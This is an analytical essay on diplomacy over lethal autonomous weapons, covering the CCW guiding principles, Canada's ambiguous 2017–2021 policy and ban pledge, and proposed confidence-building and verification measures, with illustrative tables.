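Three of the principles concern law and responsibility. IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons (a), people remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine (b), and states must ensure accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control (d). Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) remarked that no state had ever argued that IHL did not apply.

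Another three principles deal with preparation. Principle (e) repeats states' existing duty to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon. States should also consider hacking, theft by terrorists and the spread of the technology (f), and assess and reduce risks during design, testing and deployment (g).

The remaining principles, apart from (c), cover several subjects. States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law (h), an idea that Article 36 attributed mainly to the United States. They should not treat the weapons as if they were people (i) or hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology (j). Finally, the CCW offers "an appropriate framework" for the subject (k).

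Principle (c), the one added in 2019, addresses human involvement most directly. Under this principle, human-machine interaction "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages" of a weapon's life cycle, and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. States should also consider a range of factors when determining the quality and extent of this interaction, including the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole.

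The phrase "various stages" in principle (c) is broad. In 2018 the GGE had identified six, from political direction before development, through research, testing, deployment and use, to assessment afterwards. Suppose two governments own the same radar-seeking munition. One lets an officer launch it only after checking which radars are in the search area, and limits the flight to twenty minutes. The other relies on engineers who programmed the radar signatures years ago and on a general who approved the munition for the whole theatre of war. Both could say they follow principle (c). To show that the second government did not, a critic would have to prove that its practice broke the law, but how much human involvement the law requires is itself in dispute. Article 36 made a similar point about "operational context", which might mean the circumstances of a particular attack or merely that the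 navy will use the weapon at sea.

The principle was still an advance on the 2018 list, because it tied human involvement to compliance with the law and to the circumstances of use. But none of the eleven principles contains the phrase "meaningful human control" or mentions human judgement. The GGE went slightly further in its separate 2019 conclusions, where it called human judgement essential to lawful use.

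The chair's summary of the talks, an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), shows why the principles went no further. Several delegations thought that human control depended on being able to intervene after activation. Others answered that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene, as with a shell in flight, and that many existing weapons cannot be supervised in real time. Some wanted human judgement to come reasonably close in time to the attack, but the summary records no proposal for how close. A few questioned whether "human control" was a useful concept.

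The principles also do not define LAWS or mention human rights law, which governs police use. They do not address cases where a commander is formally accountable for a weapon with so much freedom of action that nobody could reasonably blame the commander for what it did. They are not binding, since the GGE affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and governments, including Canada's, went on to interpret them in their own ways. SIPRI (2021) found that states and experts still disagreed about the type and degree of human-machine interaction that IHL requires.

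### Three answers to the question of a treaty

By 2016, fourteen countries had called for a ban, according to the Canadian Bar Association, and the number roughly doubled over the next three years. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument that would ensure human control over the critical functions. Supporters of a ban could cite Heyns's moral objection. They could also argue for acting early, because governments find it much harder to give up a weapon once armies have bought it and companies profit from it. Mines Action Canada added that a ban need not harm civilian robotics, because no civilian machine needs a function for deciding whether to kill.

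The usual reply was that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, so a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Some scholars cited by Heyns even suggested that states might one day have a duty to use them. But the moral objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine. It is strongest against weapons that target people, and few people think it wrong for a ship's gun to shoot down a missile by itself. The objection therefore supports a narrower ban than many campaigners wanted.

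France and Germany preferred a political declaration that would affirm the need for human control and accountability and provide for some transparency. It appealed because governments opposed to a treaty might sign it, perhaps soon. In 2019 the two countries issued a declaration through a group called the Alliance for Multilateralism, with the eleven principles attached unchanged. Article 36 noted that this let them argue that they had kept their promise. But the declaration did not specify how much control a commander must keep, so a later treaty could have drawn little from it.

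A third group held that existing law was enough. Britain had said so in 2013, and Russia and the United States also opposed negotiating a treaty. This group pointed out that IHL already prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, including those not yet invented, and that a state that ignores the present rules might well ignore new ones. Their view was compatible with further action, such as a 2019 proposal to compile existing law and good practice on the model of the 2008 Montreux Document on private military companies.

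Governments did not agree on what existing law requires. Under the British doctrine note of 2011, an aircraft could in principle lawfully attack on the basis of its own sensors alone. At the GGE's March 2019 session, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, one delegation maintained that the law already prohibits systems without human control. Governments thus disagreed about whether a rule requiring human control exists, whereas lawyers all accept that there is a rule of proportionality and disagree about how to apply it, a dispute no treaty has ended.

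In November 2019 the CCW's parties gave the GGE 20 to 30 more days of meetings over the next two years and told it to consider all the proposals and agree on recommendations by consensus.

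## 2017 to 2021: Canada's "appropriate human involvement" and its pledge to seek a ban

When the CCW's parties endorsed the eleven guiding principles in November 2019, Canada's own policy on autonomous weapons consisted of one sentence, in which the armed forces promised "appropriate human involvement" whenever they use a capability that can kill. The sentence appears in *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, the defence policy that Defence Minister Harjit Sajjan released on 7 June 2017, according to the Department of National Defence's *Canada Unveils New Defence Policy* (2017).

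The sentence is in a passage about drones. Just before it, the Government of Canada promises that drone crews will follow the same rules of engagement as users of any other weapon, and accepts that drones may become more autonomous. Just after it, the government sets out a plan to buy an armed drone for surveillance and precision strikes. In context, the commitment looks more like reassurance about a purchase than the result of a study of autonomy.

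In November 2017, about 200 Canadian AI researchers and experts signed a letter to the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, calling for an international ban on weaponizing AI. The following June, a member of parliament asked when Trudeau would reply and whether the government was working on a national policy, since it had announced nothing "beyond a single sentence" (openparliament.ca, 2018). Meanwhile, Canadian diplomats in Geneva often repeated that sentence, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*.

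The Government of Canada's *General exchange of views* (2019), a statement to the CCW's annual meeting that November, mentioned neither human involvement nor a ban. The delegation said that legal debate should centre on compliance with IHL, including each state's duty to check its own weapons. Its only remark about prohibitions came in a passage on explosive weapons in towns, where it recalled that the CCW had succeeded in the past by "narrowly defining the weapons to be considered for prohibition".

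### The pledge of December 2019

A month later, Canada's stated policy had changed. Canadian prime ministers give each minister a mandate letter, a public list of what the minister should achieve. In the *Minister of Foreign Affairs Champagne Mandate Letter* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2019), dated 13 December 2019, Trudeau told the new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to help bring about an international ban on developing or using "fully autonomous weapons systems". This was one of six tasks under a heading on democracy, human rights and international law. Trudeau did not define the weapons or say where Champagne should pursue the ban.

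According to the Balsillie School, a Canadian school of international affairs, this was the first time the government had stated a position on a ban. Officials had previously argued that existing law was sufficient. The Ploughshares Monitor's *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban on autonomous weapons* (2020) summarised their view: weapons that made decisions on their own were already illegal. Campaigners were delighted. Mines Action Canada called the change "pretty big news" from a government that had been "waffling" for years.

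There is little sign that much followed the pledge. On 12 February 2020, officials sent Champagne a memorandum on how to deliver it. Global Affairs Canada's *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020) records the memorandum as "for information", so officials were not asking him for a decision. Nine days later, Champagne set out Canada's foreign-policy priorities in Montreal without mentioning autonomous weapons. The magazine added that the omission did not necessarily mean the minister had no intention of acting.

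The Canadian delegation stayed silent when the GGE met in September 2020, with delegates taking part online, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*. The pandemic had disrupted the talks, but that doesn't fully explain Canada's silence, since Germany took a leading role the same year.

Marc Garneau replaced Champagne in January 2021, and Trudeau did not repeat the ban in the new minister's letter. The pledge remained in force, however, because Trudeau wrote in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Supplementary Mandate Letter* (2021) that nothing in it replaced earlier commitments, and he made Garneau responsible for those of 2019. After Mélanie Joly succeeded Garneau, the Ploughshares Monitor's *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022) reported that the government appeared to have dropped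 the pledge, and remarked that this hardly mattered because nobody had ever implemented it.

### A late commentary

The fullest account of what Canada meant is its commentary on the guiding principles. The commentary is undated, but Canada wrote it before Ceasefire.ca posted a copy in 2022. The GGE had invited comments by 1 August 2020, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. SIPRI counted 23 commentaries and working papers in that round, from 26 states and other contributors. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* does not include Canada in its list of commentaries.

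UNODA lists the Canadian commentary among the written contributions to the 2021 talks, along with a second Canadian paper on possible recommendations. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists two Canadian papers under April to June of that year. Canada therefore submitted its commentary in the spring of 2021, at least eight months after the date the GGE had asked for. Garneau was foreign minister at the time and seeking a ban was still official policy, which helps explain why the commentary mentions one.

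### "Lethal" and "fully" autonomous

The commentary begins by defining "lethal autonomous weapon system", a term most governments in Geneva use for the whole subject. The Government of Canada used it for a system that is "less than fully autonomous", and wrote that a fully autonomous system could be lethal or non-lethal. By these definitions, a machine that hunted and killed soldiers without human involvement would be lethal and fully autonomous but not a lethal autonomous weapon system.

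Canada considered fully autonomous systems unacceptable because they would leave no room for appropriate human involvement. At this point it also slightly widened its 2017 commitment, from capabilities that can exert lethal force to any that can exert force.

Canada's terms were likely to confuse other delegations. The GGE exists to discuss LAWS, and Canada wanted to ban only weapons that it did not count as LAWS. The group's mandate probably covers those weapons too, because it extends to emerging technologies "in the area of" LAWS. But a diplomat who heard that Canada supported a ban could easily have thought that it wanted to prohibit the weapons most delegations were discussing.

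### Where people must be involved, and who answers for the result

On principle (c), which concerns human-machine interaction, Canada wrote that "involvement" covers both human judgement and human control. This let it avoid choosing between "judgement", the American term, and "control", the campaigners' term. Canada listed tasks for human judgement from early research to after-action reviews, including target selection and weapons release.

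If the list is a set of requirements, a person has to select each target and release each weapon. Canada's own frigates would have difficulty meeting that rule, because a Phalanx gun's computer selects targets by itself in automatic mode. More plausibly, Canada would count a sailor who turns on that mode as having exercised judgement about the targets. But an officer who sends out a radar-seeking munition for a week could make the same argument, and the commentary has no rule for distinguishing the two cases.

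Canada's treatment of accountability has a similar weakness. Under principle (b), it objected that fully autonomous weapons would make responsibility for decisions hard to trace. Under (d), it named eleven activities for which people are accountable, including software design, data loading, mission planning and the legal review itself. Suppose a munition destroys an ambulance because a technician loaded old data, a planner did not check it, and the designers gave the software no way to notice. Canada's list covers all three activities but does not show how to divide the blame. Heyns had worried about such cases. Canada's fallback is that states remain responsible for what their armed forces do, so the victims would at least have a government to hold to account.

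### How much depends on the legal review

In its answers to five of the eleven principles, Canada relied on its national legal review, a permanent procedure that covers every weapon. This makes sense for principle (e), which restates the duty to conduct such a review. But Canada also simply referred readers back to the review for principle (f), which concerns hacking, theft by terrorists and the spread of the technology. That is a poor answer because reviewers ask whether the law would prohibit using a weapon, and a weapon could pass that test while being easy to steal or to feed with false data.

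Canada favoured sharing information about legal reviews, but it did not attach an example of a review or propose a format for describing one. It had gone further on biological weapons in 2010, when it promised to publish its own yearly declarations. A comparable offer on autonomous weapons might have been to publish an outline of the questions Canadian reviewers ask about them, without the secret test results.

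In its answer under (h), Canada insisted that people keep a "determinant role" even when a machine is more accurate. Under (i), it also refused to grant weapons any legal or moral personality.

Canada's answer to (j) is in tension with the ban. That principle protects peaceful uses of autonomous technology, but Canada extended it to military benefits and wanted states to remain free to study what autonomous systems "can be appropriately tasked to do". A laboratory that tests whether software can identify tanks without human help is doing that kind of research, but it may also be developing a component of a fully autonomous weapon. Canada did not say when such research becomes weapons development.

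The first and last answers conflict more plainly. Under (a), Canada said it was committed to advancing international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. Under (k), it wrote that the CCW needed further discussion "before calling for a particular outcome". A ban is a particular outcome. Even if Canada saw it as a distant goal to be reached through discussion, a delegate instructed to follow both answers would not have known whether to ask for negotiations.

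### Two readings of the ban

Canada argues that states should prohibit the development and use of fully autonomous weapons because nobody could use one in compliance with IHL. In 2024 the Government of Canada defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that lacks appropriate human involvement. Canada already holds that the law requires such involvement, so under this definition the ban would cover only what Canada considers unlawful anyway.

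On this narrow reading, the pledge placed no new limits on Canada's weapons. Its reviewers would already have rejected any weapon that fell under the ban, and the armed forces could still buy autonomous weapons whose human involvement the reviewers considered appropriate. Before 2019, officials had started from much the same premise, that the weapons a ban would cover were already illegal, and concluded that a ban was unnecessary.

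A narrow ban would still have had some use. The law of armed conflict mainly governs how states use weapons, but the ban would also have covered development. A treaty could also have settled disagreements about the law for the states that joined it, binding even those that did not share Canada's view. The British doctrine note of 2011, for instance, took a more permissive view.

The problem with the definition is the word "appropriate". A government that wanted to send a munition out for a week could argue that its officer's involvement was appropriate, so the weapon was not fully autonomous and the ban did not apply. The ban could also cover the same munition on one mission but not on another, since involvement depends on how people use a weapon as well as on how engineers built it. A rule about use can work this way, but a rule about development has to apply before anyone has planned a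 mission.

On the stronger reading, the mandate letter means what campaigners understood it to mean. Project Ploughshares described autonomous weapons as capable of selecting and engaging targets without human control, and asked Canada to insist on human decisions at both steps. A lawyer could then tell whether the ban covers a weapon without first deciding whether the weapon is lawful. The ban would cover weapons that states might well build and their own reviewers might approve, such as a munition that reliably picks out radars in an empty desert.

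The table applies both readings to weapons like those described earlier.

| Weapon and its use | Narrow reading: no appropriate human involvement | Stronger reading: no human decision on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose crew chooses each target | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, with a sailor watching | Outside the ban | Inside, unless the treaty exempts it |
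| Radar-seeking munition, launched for twenty minutes over an area an officer has checked | Probably outside | Inside |
| The same munition, launched for days over a whole region | Depends on what the government calls appropriate | Inside |
| Weapon that attacks whatever its software chooses, with no limits from a commander | Inside, and already unlawful in Canada's view | Inside |

The second row shows the main drawback of the stronger reading, since few governments would give up a gun that shoots down missiles. Mines Action Canada wanted a treaty to prohibit only those target-selecting weapons that "by their nature pose fundamental moral or legal problems" and to impose duties of human control on all the others, so the ship's gun could stay in service under rules. Project Ploughshares also stressed that a ban would not affect the many new technologies that preserve essential human control.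 The disagreement was therefore more about whether human control has to extend to the choice of target than about how sweeping the ban should sound.

The narrow reading fits the document better as a whole. It explains how Canada could favour a ban while defending research on military autonomy, and it matches the preference for narrowly defined prohibitions that Canadian diplomats had expressed a month before the pledge. Parts of the commentary still fit the stronger reading, because Canada included target selection in its list of human tasks and described fully autonomous weapons as removing people from "part of their life cycle", not all of it.

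France drew a similar line at about the same time. Acheson (2021) reports in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence* that France proposed separating fully autonomous lethal weapons from partially autonomous ones and prohibiting only the first group, which it limited to systems that would operate without any human interaction. Canada's category could be wider, depending on how "appropriate" is interpreted. An operator who starts a weapon without understanding what it will attack has interacted with it, but has hardly been appropriately involved.

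### The critics and the government's answer

Project Ploughshares complained that the meaning of "appropriate" was "anybody's guess" and suspected that the word allowed for cases requiring no human involvement. It urged Canada to adopt "meaningful human control" and to work out the details with like-minded states such as Austria. It also wanted Canada to help move the discussion elsewhere if the CCW stayed deadlocked. In its commentary, Canada instead kept the word "appropriate" from 2017 and endorsed the CCW as the right forum.

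The other complaint was that Canada hardly took part. Project Ploughshares said it had been "more an observer than a participant" since 2014, and in 2022 its magazine described silence as standard for Canada. The complaint is fair for 2020 but overstated for 2021. Besides its two papers, Canada made a joint submission with Australia, Japan, Britain and the United States. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Canadian speakers at all three formal sessions, on at least eight days. But Canada spoke much less than the most active delegations; on 2 December, for example, it spoke once and the United States four times.

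A speaker list also doesn't show whether anyone argued for a ban. At informal consultations in the summer of 2021, Canada said there was "a growing perspective" that fully autonomous weapons would be inconsistent with a feminist foreign policy, a rather distant way to describe a position it was supposed to be promoting. Acheson, who edits Reaching Critical Will's reports and opposes the weapons altogether, thought Canada was siding with the countries developing them despite its minister's mandate.

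The magazine blamed a lack of political will and suggested that Canada was following its allies, above all the United States, which preferred a flexible code of conduct. It also suspected that the defence department wanted to keep its options open and that the foreign ministry disagreed. In March 2022, Canada co-sponsored a set of voluntary principles with the United States and four other countries instead of joining 23 states that wanted limits on certain weapons. This fits the magazine's explanation but does not prove that the departments disagreed. Martin's *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* later called the whole approach "studied ambiguity". Martin favours a binding treaty but found the earlier ambiguity understandable.

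The government responds to the charge of vagueness by saying that the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon and its use. In the commentary, Canada asked those who deploy a weapon to consider the surroundings, the mission, the type of weapon and target, the operators' training, the weapon's predicted performance, the quality and security of its data, and the geopolitical context. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants the same amount of human control for every weapon, because a rule strict enough for a drone crew could be fatal for a ship under missile attack.

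It is a weaker reply to the critics' actual complaint, because a list of factors is not yet a standard. The proportionality rule also depends on circumstances, but it contains a test, that harm to civilians must not be excessive. Canada listed factors to consider without saying how much control was enough, or even whether each factor increased or reduced it. Article 36 had at least said that a larger search area or a longer flight reduces control. An officer with unreliable data would know from Canada's list to take the problem into account, but not whether to shorten the flight, keep an operator watching or leave the weapon on the ground.

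## 2017 to 2025: proposals to share information on reviews, policies and incidents

Canada never said what governments should share about their weapons reviews, but diplomats and researchers elsewhere had more detailed ideas. Some wanted governments to disclose their procedures, and others wanted rules for encounters between one country's autonomous craft and another country's forces. Puscas (2024), a researcher at UNIDIR, reports in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that the GGE's chair had put confidence-building on the group's timetable by March 2023. Governments that disagreed about a treaty still supported the idea, but Puscas found that they had not discussed at any length what the measures would contain.

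### Legal reviews, policies and tests

In November 2017, France and Germany proposed a political declaration that included information sharing. Digital Watch reports that the GGE's 2018 list of options described such a declaration as having "elements of transparency and technology review". Governments would share some information about their practices and jointly monitor new technology, which could reduce the risk that one government overestimates what another is building and rushes to match it. The wording did not specify who would report, how often, or on what.

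Later lists were no more definite. The chair's summary of April 2021 listed a compilation of existing law, with good practices and information sharing. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists five options, from a treaty to no new legal measures, but none of its recommendations concerns sharing information.

A more concrete proposal is for states to share how they conduct Article 36 reviews. Heyns urged states in 2013 to be open about how they review weapons, and UNIDIR included a version of this idea in a list of possible measures in 2024. A government would publish the steps and methods of its reviews and name the departments and experts that take part, but withhold sensitive details. Wealthier governments could also pay to train reviewers in other countries. These measures are meant to reduce the risk that a state fields a weapon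 nobody has properly examined, which then attacks civilians or a neighbour's patrol.

The most useful thing a rival could learn from such an outline is whether a software update triggers a new review. If it does, lawyers will at least look at a weapon again when its behaviour changes. The rival would still not learn what the lawyers decided. Even the United States, which encourages other countries to hold strict legal reviews, does not share its reviews of specific weapons, according to CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre.

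Publishing national policy is the measure that governments have tried most. The public American directive of 2012, for example, sets out which weapons need the approval of three senior officials, but it does not list the weapons they have approved. Puscas counts national strategies on military AI as an early form of confidence-building, since other governments can learn from them what a state considers responsible. But a strategy does not open a channel between adversaries or show how a government would handle an accident. Horowitz and Scharre add that officials inside a ministry can cite a published policy when they ask for more testing. If the armed forces plainly ignore the policy, other governments will stop believing it.

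Horowitz and Scharre also proposed that armed forces publish how they test AI systems, without revealing what the systems can do, and that governments agree on common testing standards. They were worried about a race to the bottom, in which rival governments cut their trials short because each expects the other to field a weapon soon. If each knows that the other still insists on long trials, both have less reason to hurry.

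The drawback is that good testing makes weapons more effective, including an enemy's. A government would have to decide whether it would rather face a reliable enemy drone or an unreliable one. In peacetime the unreliable one is probably worse, because a malfunction near a border could start a war that neither side wants. Once a war has begun, the reliable one may be worse.

### A common vocabulary

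In 2025 Brazil submitted a working paper on using a technical standard from the IEEE, an engineering association, as a building block for confidence-building measures. The standard is an ontology, a structured set of terms and the relations between them, for robots and automated systems designed with ethics in mind. The paper appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

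A shared vocabulary would reduce simple misunderstanding. If a government announces that its drones are "supervised", meaning that an operator can call off an attack, its neighbour may think that an operator approves every attack. The first government could prevent this just by explaining what it means by the word, which would reveal no military secrets. European states already do something similar for cyber security. Under OSCE measures dating from 2013, they voluntarily exchange lists of their national terms and hope eventually to agree on a glossary.

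Autonomous weapons need agreed definitions more than most subjects do. *Meaningful Human Command*, a 2026 paper on military robots, notes that there is no universally accepted definition, standard or benchmark for deciding objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) suggests building definitions from parts. A basic definition would say what all such weapons do, and an added clause would give the level of autonomy and say whether the weapon can rewrite its own programming or goals. Governments would first have to agree on the levels, but a government could then declare a weapon at a stated level and others would know what it was claiming.

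Common terms make declarations easier to compare but no more truthful. Governments can develop confidence-building measures before they agree on terms. Participants at a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024 pointed out that states had done this for outer space without ever agreeing on what a space weapon was.

### Rules for encounters

Suppose an armed, uncrewed boat meets a foreign patrol ship in disputed waters. A human captain can follow an instruction such as "defend our claim, but don't start a war", but the boat follows its programming, even if its programmers never imagined this situation. If it has lost its radio link, the government that sent it can't call it back. The patrol ship's crew can't tell whether a sudden turn towards them was an order, a programmed response or a fault.

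Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in 2021, modelled on the American-Soviet naval agreement of 1972. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave, mainly at sea and in the air. Governments would tell one another about planned deployments to disputed areas, and their armed forces would consult about incidents, perhaps over a hotline. Its main advantage is that other navies can observe how a boat behaves without having to read its code.

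One possible rule is that autonomous craft never shoot first. A government could adopt it alone by announcing that its uncrewed ships will fire only if attacked. If every government did so, no machine would start a fight. Such rules work best when breaking them also hurts the state that breaks them.

Such agreements fail when states gain by breaking them. Before the First World War, the rules for attacking merchant ships suited vessels that could safely approach on the surface. A submarine that surfaced was easy to sink, so the rules collapsed. More recently, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between them continued. Even so, in February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, argued for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, citing the 1972 agreement.

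Governments could also mark autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or radio signals. Fighter pilots already tilt their wings to show a rival the missiles underneath. That signal is believable because the rival can see the missiles, whereas a light that means "autonomous" requires trust in the state that fitted it. Many craft can also switch modes during a mission. Crews have sometimes misunderstood the automation on their own equipment, so foreign crews would probably do worse. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand can be more dangerous than no signal.

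Another proposal would keep autonomous craft out of certain places, such as demilitarised zones, airline routes or areas where territorial claims overlap. The other side could detect a violation on radar. However, a government might refuse to keep its drones out of waters it considers its own, because staying away could look like giving up the claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect such zones to work best where both sides already acknowledge the dispute and have arrangements to keep their forces apart.

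Contact channels are the most flexible of these measures. In UNIDIR's version, officers from different countries would meet regularly, perhaps every year, to discuss situations in which autonomous systems might cause escalation. Participants at the 2024 workshop also raised the possibility of reporting incidents and signalling that a system had behaved unexpectedly. A navy could tell its neighbour that an autonomous boat crossing their maritime boundary has a fault and that a ship is coming to collect it. The neighbour might not believe this, but it would have a reason to wait an hour before opening fire. Such channels are hardest to set up between governments that distrust each other, although these governments need them most.

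In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto argues for extending Europe's system of military notices and visits to AI. Romansky's *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents confidence-building measures as a response to the deadlock over global rules. The Canadian policy brief *Trust by Design?* (2025) calls these measures necessary between states, notably the United States and China.

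### What governments have tried and what they say they would accept

UNIDIR has done the most systematic work on which measures governments might adopt. Its project began with a framing paper by Puscas (2022), and the first phase listed the risks of military and other security uses of AI. In the second phase, at the May 2024 workshop, delegates from all the UN's regional groups gave possible measures separate scores from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact.

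| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Fund training for legal reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on principles or limits for specific high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish an outline of legal review methods | 3.0 | 3.3 |
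| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates liked national strategies best but expected more impact from agreed limits on high-risk uses. They were more willing to pay for other countries' legal reviewers than to describe their own reviews. Military talks scored well on both popularity and expected impact, perhaps because they create no obligations. The differences are small, and Puscas treats the scores as illustrative, since another group of states might have answered differently. Some delegates may also have given the code of conduct lower scores because their governments were pressing for a treaty and did not want to promote an alternative.

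Governments have therefore mostly tried the easier measures. They have published policies, described legal reviews in general terms, as Canada did in 2021, and held discussions in the GGE, which many delegations regard as confidence-building in themselves. From 2023, a number of them also joined a US-led political declaration on military AI. Academics from rival countries have held unofficial talks since at least 2021. Because the participants do not speak for their governments, they can test ideas at little political risk but can't commit anyone to them.

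The incidents agreement, markings, excluded areas and common testing standards have remained proposals. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether the incidents agreement was feasible. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, CNAS then held a workshop, where one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building for uncrewed and autonomous systems that day than in all the time before. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that little work had gone into the details.

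### Why counting and inspection reveal so little

The same physical weapon can either wait for an operator or attack on its own, according to an article in Lawfare, an American website on law and security, which argues that states could still agree on a ban. For example, two drones may have the same camera, radio and warhead, but when their software recognises a tank, one sends a picture to an operator and waits, while the other attacks. The only difference may be a few lines of code or one setting.

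Most of the inspection methods that worked for tanks and troops do not work for software. An inspector who counts 400 drones before a software update will count 400 afterwards. If the inspector asks to see the software, the owner can show one version and load another the next day. Examining the code thoroughly might also teach the inspector's country how to jam or fool the drone, so the owner has a good reason to refuse.

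AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors distinguished the SS-20, a Soviet missile banned by treaty, from the SS-25, which was allowed and looked the same from outside. Their warheads were arranged differently, so the missiles gave off different patterns of neutrons, which a detector could measure. AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) draws the same contrast with uranium. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but in a data centre they would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computing.

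Hardware can still provide some clues. If a munition has no radio or cable link, nobody can approve its attack in flight, so either a person fixed the target before launch or the software will choose one. The presence of a link does not show that operators will use it to approve the attack. An inspector can therefore sometimes rule out human approval of the final attack, but can hardly ever confirm it.

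This is a problem for honest governments too. A state that requires an operator to approve each strike has no good way to prove it. A cautious neighbour will plan as if the state does not require approval, and may remove human approval from its own weapons to keep up.

### Research on checking the software, 2025 and 2026

The most ambitious proposal is to build verification into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with an additional processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could confirm certain facts about what the chip is doing without revealing everything else. A state might use it to prove that its drones need a human in the loop.

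The processor could work in two ways. In the weaker version, it only sends reports, so the state could stop them and break its promise at any time, though other states would notice that the reports had stopped. In the stronger version, the processor blocks software that breaks the agreed rule. The state might still swap it for an ordinary processor when war begins, and Aarne and Petrie have no settled answer to this. Engineers would also have to turn a phrase such as "human in the loop" into a rule that a processor can check. Aarne and Petrie call the idea of binding guarantees for military systems "still quite speculative".

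Other countries would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one of *n* tampered devices would then be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% for 1,000 tampered devices but only about 10% for 100. Sampling would therefore work better against large-scale cheating than against a small batch meant for one drone squadron, although the proposal includes several other safeguards.

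Cryptographers can also prove that a particular program produced a particular output without revealing the program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment with Llama-13B, a language model, in which each proof took 803 seconds on a powerful chip. At that speed, a state could check a sample of old records, but a drone could not produce a proof before each strike. The software in a munition may be much smaller and quicker to check, but the proof would still show which program ran, not whether a person had thought about the target.

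*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres and chip factories as currently deployable, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding form, which combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. Inspections could show where a country trains large AI models, but they would reveal little about a munition, because its software can run far from any data centre. Much of the recent research has the same limitation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, concentrates on general-purpose AI and mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible subject of regulation.

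There is less research on the weapons themselves. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is about checking whether a machine such as a military drone contains AI and, if so, which functions the AI could command. This is a sensible way to narrow the problem, because software with no connection to a weapon's trigger cannot fire it. But a loitering munition needs such a connection to attack, so the test would help more with surveillance drones. CSET also found that few people had proposed practical methods.

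*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes using techniques from drone forensics after an attack to check whether a human controlled the weapon. Investigators might recover a memory chip from the wreckage, or compare the time of the strike with records of radio traffic. If a drone attacked while heavy jamming cut it off from its operator, it may have acted autonomously. This method examines actual attacks rather than promises, and the fear of exposure might deter some governments. However, it gives no warning before an attack, and an explosive drone tends to destroy the evidence.

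### One software update, seen from next door

An invented case shows how the measures differ. A country owns 400 loitering munitions. When a munition finds a possible target, an operator looks at the picture and approves or refuses the strike. In January, engineers write an update that lets the munition attack any air-defence launcher it recognises without an operator's approval. Lawyers review the update in March, the defence ministry changes its rules in May, and army units install the new software in June. The army flies the munitions in an exercise near the border in September and uses them in a border clash the following February.

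The table shows what the neighbour would learn if the country honestly carried out each measure.

| Measure | What the neighbour learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| Counting or looking at the munitions | There are still 400, and they look the same | Never learns of the change |
| Outline of legal review practice | Lawyers review software updates, but nothing about this one | Before January |
| Published testing methods | How the army tests updates, but nothing about this one | Before January |
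| Published national policy | Operators no longer approve each strike, if the policy is that specific | May |
| Shared vocabulary | What the words in the new policy mean | May |
| Reporting chip in each munition | The approval step has gone, or the reports have stopped | June |
| Notice under an incidents agreement | Autonomous munitions will fly near the border | Shortly before the exercise in September |
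| Marking | This munition is in autonomous mode | During the exercise |
| Contact channel | The country's answer to a direct question | Whenever the neighbour asks |
| Forensic investigation | Probably nobody approved the strike | After February |

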